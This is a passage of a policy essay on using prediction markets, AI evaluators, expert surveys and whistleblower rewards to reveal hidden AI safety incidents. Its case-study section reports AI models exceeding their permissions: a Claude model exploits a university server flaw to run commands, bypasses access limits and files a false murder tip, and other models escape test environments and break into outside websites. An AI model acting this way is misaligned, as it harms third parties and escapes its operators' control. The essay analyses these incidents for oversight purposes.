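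A company's stock market listing also affects what the public would learn without a prediction market. In 2023 the SEC adopted a rule that requires listed companies to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material, meaning important to investors. The government can allow a delay for national security reasons. A contract on a confirmed theft would settle more reliably if the company had to follow this rule, but there would be less time for an insider's bet to give a warning. The most useful bets would come while managers were still deciding whether the incident was material.

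### Names, states and Congress

On 23 November 2026 the CFTC announced another final rule, on data reporting for fully collateralised event contracts, in which both sides deposit the most they could lose (Crowdfund Insider, *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts*, 2026). From 29 January 2027, exchanges must collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, 2026). This would make it easier to enforce a limit on each insider's position, but it would also create a record of who had bet on a break-in, which investigators could ask for. An engineer with her employer's permission to bet might not mind, but one without it has another reason to use a foreign exchange.

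According to Gayed, a proposal that the agency published on 3 December would restrict advertising, undisclosed payments to influencers and the use of credit cards. These limits may well be good for casual traders, but if fewer of them bet, insiders will have less to win.

States are fighting the CFTC over whether they can regulate the same exchanges as gambling businesses. Most of the dispute concerns sport. In February the agency filed a brief in the federal appeals court that covers Nevada, asserting that it alone has authority over prediction markets. It later proposed to write that claim into its rules, according to Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*. Hall suggested that the exchanges subsidise contracts on AI. If the states won, those contracts would suffer mostly because the exchanges would have less sports revenue to pay for the subsidies.

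Bills in Congress have mostly sought tighter limits. In January 2026 Representative Ritchie Torres proposed barring federal officials from trading event contracts on government matters when they hold inside information. The BETS OFF Act, which Senator Chris Murphy and Representative Greg Casar introduced in March, would ban contracts on war, terrorism, and events whose outcome someone already knows or controls. That last category would cover nearly every contract where an AI insider's knowledge would be useful, including those on release dates. Bills that Congress doesn't pass by early January 2027 will lapse.

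### Britain and the European Union

Britain regulates betting on events mainly as gambling. In 2019 its financial regulator banned firms from selling ordinary investors binary options, which pay a fixed sum or nothing, so a public market on AI risks would most likely have to be a licensed betting exchange.

In British gambling law, the offence of cheating can also apply to insiders. In April 2025 the Gambling Commission charged 15 people, including a former Conservative MP, over bets on the date of the 2024 general election. Cheating concerns the fairness of the bet rather than a duty to whoever supplied the information. A company's consent, which is central to a misappropriation case in the US, might therefore be no defence in Britain.

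In 2018, the EU's securities regulator stopped firms from marketing binary options to ordinary investors, and national regulators then made similar bans permanent. Bets on other events fall under each country's gambling laws. Polymarket closed its exchange to French users in 2024 after France's gambling regulator began looking into it. If a company with staff in San Francisco, London and Paris gave them all permission to bet, only the staff in San Francisco might be able to use it.

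### What a permission would have to change

In the US, a small scheme might not need a new statute. An AI company's board would adopt a written licence allowing staff to bet on named contracts, and amend its confidentiality agreements to permit this. Testing organisations and contractors would have to do the same for their own staff. The licence would exclude anyone who decides whether the company confirms an incident, and would protect people from dismissal for permitted bets. An exchange would also have to change its rules, since Kalshi forbids trading on non-public information even if the employer allows it.

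A research market on AI incidents, with small stakes and licensed insiders, could start by asking the CFTC for a letter in which the agency's staff say they would not recommend enforcement action. The Iowa Electronic Markets have operated under such letters for decades, and PredictIt started under one in 2014, with an $850 limit as a condition. The letter wouldn't bind the Justice Department or the SEC, so the scheme would also have to avoid contracts that depend on events serious enough to affect a listed company's finances.

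This route is weak because it depends on the employer. A company that wants outsiders to know about its failures can publish them, but one that wants to hide them won't license its staff to bet. To reach companies that hide their failures, Congress would have to provide that a bet on an approved safety contract breaches no duty, whatever the employer says, and forbid retaliation. It would also have to decide whether to cover government testers, and give the CFTC or the SEC clear authority over contracts about a single company. Congress can make exceptions to derivatives law, and has already excluded onions and film box-office receipts from the legal definition of a commodity. But none of the bills described above moves towards licensing insiders to bet.

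Without a statute, much would depend on when the company gave its consent. Managers asked for it the week after a break-in will refuse. If they had published a standing licence a year earlier, they could still withdraw it, but traders would see the withdrawal and wonder why. If the licence required 90 days' notice of withdrawal, staff could also bet on the reason during that period.

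## Whether a price would warn anyone in time

Suppose the employer, the exchange and the regulator all let the engineer bet, and the price of a contract on a security incident at her company jumps from 8 cents to 30. For her bet to be useful, someone with the power to act must notice the jump, believe it, and respond before the harm happens or the news comes out another way. Noticing is the easiest step, because any regulator or reporter can set an alert on a price.

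### One real alarm in eleven

Whether to believe the jump depends on how often prices jump for no good reason. Suppose a company has a serious hidden danger in one month out of 200. In 60% of those months, insiders bet enough to make the price jump. In 3% of the other months it jumps anyway, because of a rumour, a gambler or a manipulator. The chance that a jump comes from a month with a hidden danger is

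0.005 × 0.6 / (0.005 × 0.6 + 0.995 × 0.03) ≈ 9%

A regulator who watched ten such companies for 17 years would see about 2,000 months of trading. Ten of those months would contain a hidden danger, and the price would jump in six of them. It would also jump in about 60 of the months without one. The regulator would therefore see about four jumps a year, but would wait nearly three years, on average, between jumps that coincided with a hidden danger.

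The inputs are only illustrative, but 60% is probably too high for the share of dangerous months in which insiders would make the price jump. Van Dyke allegedly bought more than 400,000 shares before the Maduro raid without any lasting effect on the price. If the share were only 20%, a jump would mean about a 3% chance of danger.

A 9% chance is still 18 times the usual one, which justifies an inquiry but not a shutdown. If it costs $500,000 to question the company and read its logs, a regulator who investigates every jump spends about $5.5 million for each real danger. If a month's halt costs a company $500 million, halting after every jump costs about $5.5 billion for each real danger. Such a rule would also let a rival shut down a competitor for about $1,500 on average, the cost of moving a thinly funded contract from 2 cents to 20. A halt might be worth it for a danger that was both enormous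 and too fast for an inquiry, but a regulator can't tell from a price jump whether the danger is of that kind.

The inquiry can supply the missing evidence. If it finds a real danger 80% of the time and reports a non-existent one 5% of the time, a positive finding after a price jump raises the chance that the danger is real from 9% to about 62%. That would make a halt much easier to defend.

A regulator could also wait to see whether a jump lasts. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) compares two jumps in Polymarket's contract on Donald Trump winning the 2024 election. The price rose 11 cents after the June debate, but four hours later it was only 2 cents above its starting point. It also rose 11 cents after the attempt on Trump's life in July, and it stayed there. Suppose a rule that a jump must last a week cut false alarms from 3% of months to 1%, and real alarms from 60% to 50%.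 A lasting jump would then mean a 20% chance of danger. But waiting a week shortens the warning, and a rich enough company could avoid an inquiry by pushing the price back down.

People may also read too much into a price that doesn't move. In the example, a quiet month lowers the chance of a hidden danger only from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 480. Nechepurenko argues that people tend to treat a high probability as a settled matter. They could easily treat a 2-cent price as proof of safety, even if nobody with relevant knowledge had traded the contract.

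### The false murder tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models on real websites and servers. The models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on one of their tools. One case has public dates for each step, so we can ask when a bet could have helped.

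According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch and the BBC, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages late on 18 July 2026. It reached a police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form, claiming to have seen someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description.

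Apparently nobody knew at first what had happened, so no contract could have revealed it. Anthropic had a log that no one had read. The police site had recorded the tip as spam, and police learned that a model had written it only when Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic began reviewing its test logs after OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and on 30 July reported three incidents in which Claude had got into outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth, from January, which the first search had missed. Staff found the missing logs in August while gathering material to share with METR,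 a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, so the company didn't know about the January incident for about seven months.

By August an exchange could have listed a contract on whether Anthropic would report another unauthorised action by Claude before the end of the year. It would have paid out on 9 September, when Anthropic reported the January incident, so an insider who learned of the murder tip later that month would have needed a new contract. Her chance of profiting would have depended on its wording. Anthropic was still searching, so a contract covering any unintended action would probably have been expensive from the start. A contract covering only incidents as serious as the first four would have been cheap, because Anthropic had scanned about 481 million logs and found nothing else as severe. But it would not have paid out in October, because Anthropic considers the later cases much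 less severe. An exchange is very unlikely to have listed a contract specifically on a false murder tip.

Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, according to TechCrunch. It told the police on 7 October (by the police's account) or 8 October (by Anthropic's), and published its report on 9 October. A bet could have come at most 11 days before the report. More people knew as publication approached, because Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved, so the price would probably have moved most in the last few days.

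It's hard to see who could have used those 11 days. The police could have searched their records if someone had told them what to look for, but they couldn't have worked that out from a contract that rose from 85 cents to 95. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Detection took 72 days and reporting took nine, and a market could have shortened only the reporting.

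OpenAI's disclosure in July was useful to Anthropic because it explained what had gone wrong, so Anthropic knew to look for tests in which a model could have reached the internet. A jump in the price of a contract on OpenAI would, by itself, have given Anthropic little idea where to look.

Anthropic's report has gaps too. It doesn't give the number of incidents or how often the models behaved this way, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*. A market couldn't easily have filled these gaps, because an exchange can't settle a contract on a number that nobody publishes.

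Anthropic chose to publish, but a market should matter more when a company doesn't publish. The table compares the longest warning a bet could have given in each of four incidents.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When the public knew | Most notice a bet could have given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude's false murder tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 9 October | 11 days |
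| An early Claude Opus 4.6 gets into an outside system | January 2026 | August | 9 September | 39 days |
| Google's Gemini gets into three companies' websites | May 2026 | Not public | September | About four months |
| A hacker copies OpenAI's internal messages | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | July 2024 | About 15 months |

Bot Mutiny, citing The Verge, reports that Gemini guessed login details during a security test and that Google disclosed the incident only after the Wall Street Journal approached it. The four-month figure is right only if Google's staff knew at once. Even so, reporters broke both this story and the OpenAI one, so a market would have had to reveal the incidents before reporters did, as well as before the companies did.

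### What early disclosure costs

Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. In one case, Claude couldn't reach a tool on a university's server. It found a script there that returned any requested file, used the script to read the script's own code, and found a flaw that let Claude run commands on the server. Anyone who knew which university it was could have tried the same thing.

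A price jump reveals much less than a leaked log, but other traders will look for its cause, and foreign intelligence agencies may too. An engineer who has bought "Yes" also has a reason to give a reporter the details before the university has repaired its server, because she gets paid only if the story comes out before the deadline. Early bets can also spoil a careful announcement, as the Center for AI Safety complained when traders bet on its statement.

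Companies might respond to insider betting by telling fewer people about problems. Suppose each person who learns of a problem has a 2% chance of betting on it. If 50 people know, the chance that at least one of them bets is about 64%. If only five know, it falls to about 10%. Most of the warnings would then never reach the market, and 45 people who might have helped fix the problem wouldn't know about it. Companies might also search less thoroughly for problems. Nobody outside Anthropic knew about the January incident, and Anthropic's managers would have had less reason to keep looking if traders could profit from each discovery before the company had told the people affected.

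A price can also change the behaviour it forecasts. Nechepurenko describes a self-defeating case, in which people respond to a price by preventing the event, and a self-fulfilling one, in which their response makes the event more likely. For example, a high price on a security failure might drive away the engineers who could have prevented it. But the evidence comes from elections and interest rates, and Nechepurenko acknowledges that nobody has separated the effect of prices from the effect of other news people see at the same time.

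If traders expect a high price to prompt a repair, that expectation can keep the price too low to prompt one. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an incident occurs, and a fault makes the chance of an incident 20% if nobody repairs it and 2% if somebody does. A regulator opens an inquiry, which leads to a repair, whenever the price rises above 10 cents. Traders who know this won't pay 11 cents, because the inquiry would then begin and the contract would be worth only 2 cents. The price stays at 10 cents, no inquiry begins, and the risk remains 20% even though everyone in the market knows about the fault.

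The regulator could do better by making an inquiry gradually more likely as the price rises. If the chance of an inquiry rose steadily from zero at 0 cents to 100% at 20 cents, the price would settle at about 10.5 cents and an inquiry would follow about half the time. But traders would still profit most from warnings the regulator ignored.

A conditional contract might reverse that incentive. It would pay out if an inquiry found a serious fault, and the exchange would return all stakes if no inquiry took place. Suppose again that the inquiry finds a real fault 80% of the time and reports a non-existent one 5% of the time. If an engineer who knows of a fault buys at 20 cents, her contract is worth 80 cents once the inquiry opens, so she wants the regulator to listen. A manipulator who buys at 20 cents to cause a false alarm expects to lose 15 cents a contract. The contract would also settle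 within months. But someone who had planted the fault would still profit, and traders would have to trust inquirers who might prefer to find a fault.

### Other ways to learn what insiders know

A public market has to compete with several other ways of getting the same information.

| Method | What comes out | Who learns it | How soon | What the insider gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public prediction market | A probability | Everyone | Minutes after a bet | Trading profit |
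| Market inside the company | A probability | Managers | Minutes after a bet | Small prizes |
| AI evaluators | Probabilities and sealed reasons | A regulator | Continuously | Nothing |
| Expert survey | A risk estimate | The government | Perhaps once a year | Payment for informative answers |
| Embedded evaluators | Findings with evidence | The company, then the public | Weeks or months | Nothing |
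| Whistleblowing | Documents and an explanation | A regulator or reporter | Whenever she decides | Legal protection, sometimes a large award |

A market inside the company avoids most of the legal problems, because the employer has agreed to the bets and the information stays within the company. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that the markets they studied forecast well, but prices at Google were too optimistic about the company, which is the wrong bias for a warning system. Only managers would see the prices, and they may be the ones hiding the problem. A company could fix that by giving the prices to its regulator or outside evaluators.

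Internal markets are suited to collecting doubts, which whistleblowers rarely report. If 20 engineers each think a safeguard is a little weaker than their managers believe, none of them has enough to report to a regulator, but their combined trades could move the price.

### Forecasts by AI evaluators

*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes replacing the human insider with AI. A government agency or its contractor would run several forecasting models, called evaluators, with read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI company. Each evaluator would estimate the chance of specific disasters over the next one, three, six and 12 months if the company carried on as planned. A high enough probability would trigger a pause in development, followed by a human audit. The company could resume once the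 forecast risk of resuming had stayed lower for a fixed period.

Abaluck wants each forecast to be as precise as a Polymarket or Kalshi contract, and gives a template with an example.

| What the forecast must fix | Example |
| --- | --- |
| The condition | OpenAI releases GPT-7 for general use by software developers before 1 June 2028, without stronger biosecurity safeguards |
| The outcome | A biological incident involving AI kills at least a million people |
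| The deadline | 1 June 2029 |
| The place | Anywhere in the world |
| The model's role | The incident would not have happened without GPT-7, or GPT-7 contributed substantially |

An exchange would struggle with such a contract, as with any on a distant catastrophe. An evaluator doesn't need a payout or a trading partner, so the plan avoids the problems of liquidity and waiting. The condition also avoids the stuck price in the earlier example, because a regulator stepping in doesn't change a forecast of what happens if the company carries on. Abaluck accepts that such a forecast doesn't show which response is right, for much the same reason that conditional prices are a poor guide to decisions.

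Under the plan, evaluators could also find dangers that no employee has noticed. If their access had included test logs, an evaluator might have spotted the false murder tip within hours, 72 days before Anthropic's staff did. Searching the logs seems practical, since Claude reviewed 9.2 million of the 481 million logs in Anthropic's own search. But evaluators might still miss incidents, as Anthropic's automated search in July missed a whole set of logs.

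Nobody has shown that evaluators can forecast catastrophes. Abaluck finds that the best models in 2025 and 2026 forecast about as well as the median member of the public, but worse than superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions. Inside access should help, and Abaluck proposes testing this on events that settle often, such as release dates, benchmark scores and minor security incidents. But a model that forecasts release dates very well could still be poor at forecasting an event that kills a million people.

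Evaluators might also collude with the models they are watching, or miss code that a company or a model has hidden. Abaluck would use models from different sources, not tell the companies which ones, and punish deliberate concealment, if necessary with criminal charges. To protect trade secrets, the evaluators would run on isolated computers and release only probabilities, with their reasons sealed for the regulator. The regulator could therefore see why a forecast had changed, which nobody can do with a price.

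Abaluck doesn't settle on a threshold for a pause, but argues that a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would demand immediate action. If the forecasts are as unreliable as the price jumps in the earlier example, it would be better to audit before pausing for all but the most extreme forecasts.

### Fees set by expert surveys

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure AI companies against disasters too large for private insurers. Companies training models above a certain size would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. The fee would depend on risk estimates from a regular survey of experts, including the AI companies themselves.

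The survey would pay people through a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be commoner than respondents predicted. Suppose the question is whether a certain disaster has more than a 1% chance of happening, and everyone expects 15% of respondents to answer yes. If 30% do, the main part of the score for each "yes" is

ln(0.30/0.15) ≈ 0.69

A "no" scores ln(0.70/0.85), or about −0.19. People who have seen signs of danger tend to expect that others have seen them too, so they think the rest underestimate how many will answer yes. Answering honestly is then their best choice, as long as they believe most others are honest.

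This payment doesn't depend on whether the disaster happens, so the method works even for extinction and gives nobody a reason to cause the disaster. *Secondary Risk Markets*, an online post that its author calls half-baked, instead makes insurers bet against each other on the size of a risk. In its example, one insurer thinks a borrowed $1,000 camera has a 5% chance of breaking and another thinks the chance is 9%, and their bets would bring the price of cover to about $70. But the author concedes that nobody could collect on extinction, and a reader points out that the second insurer would gain if the camera broke.

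Trout recognises that AI companies would want to report low risks so they could pay lower fees. One remedy is to ignore a company's own answers when setting its fee, though that would tempt it to exaggerate the risks to raise its rivals' fees. Another is to make sure most respondents are independent. Trout also argues that a company can reveal how risky its secrets are without revealing the secrets, which would be an advantage over a leak.

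The survey would be bad at catching a lone engineer's discovery. She might have to wait a year for the next survey, and her employer might answer it for her. The scoring also works against her because it rewards knowledge that several people share. If everyone expects 2% of respondents to answer yes and only 1% do, a "yes" scores −0.69. A market would instead pay most to the first person who acts on what they know.

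### Evaluators on the premises

AI companies have begun giving outside evaluators inside access. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic signed an agreement that gave METR wide access for an initial eight weeks and let Anthropic staff share confidential information with METR. In October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations that let OpenAI redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

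Embedded evaluators can ask an engineer what worries her, read the log she mentions and explain it to the public, without her having to risk any money. They may help even before they start work, since Anthropic found the January incident while preparing logs for METR. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, another evaluator, argued after the October report that AI needs "independent, credible, third-party verification". Transluce has an interest in that conclusion, but the January incident supports it.

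The weakness is that the company chooses whom to admit. A company that wanted to hide a theft could refuse access or limit it to subjects unrelated to security. A public market could in principle cover such a company, but the company's staff would then be betting without permission.

### Paying and protecting whistleblowers

An employee of a listed AI company can report to the SEC that her employer has misled investors, for example by concealing a serious theft. If the resulting penalties exceed $1 million, the SEC pays her between 10% and 30% of what it collects. On a $50 million penalty she would receive at least $5 million, a hundred times the $50,000 the engineer could expect to make from a logarithmic market with *b* at $168,000. She can report anonymously through a lawyer, and her employer may not use a confidentiality agreement to stop her. The CFTC runs a similar program for the markets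 it regulates.

These awards are for exposing violations of financial law, so she would probably get nothing for reporting an alarming test result that the company never misrepresented to investors. Even a successful case can take years. The regulator also learns of the problem long before the public does, though that is an advantage when the details are dangerous.

Laws written for AI protect whistleblowers but don't pay them. California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, protects staff who work on the most serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. This protection doesn't cover most employees or disclosures to reporters. The law also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. In the European Union, whistleblower protection has covered people who report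 breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

At a *b* of $168,000, a sponsor would have to set aside $656,000 for a single contract. It could instead offer that sum to the first employee whose report of a serious hidden danger was confirmed by an independent inquiry. She would have to explain the danger, she would risk none of her savings, and nobody would have to guess beforehand what the danger might be. Like a market, the prize would tempt someone to create a fault and profit from it, but she would have to give investigators her evidence before she could collect.
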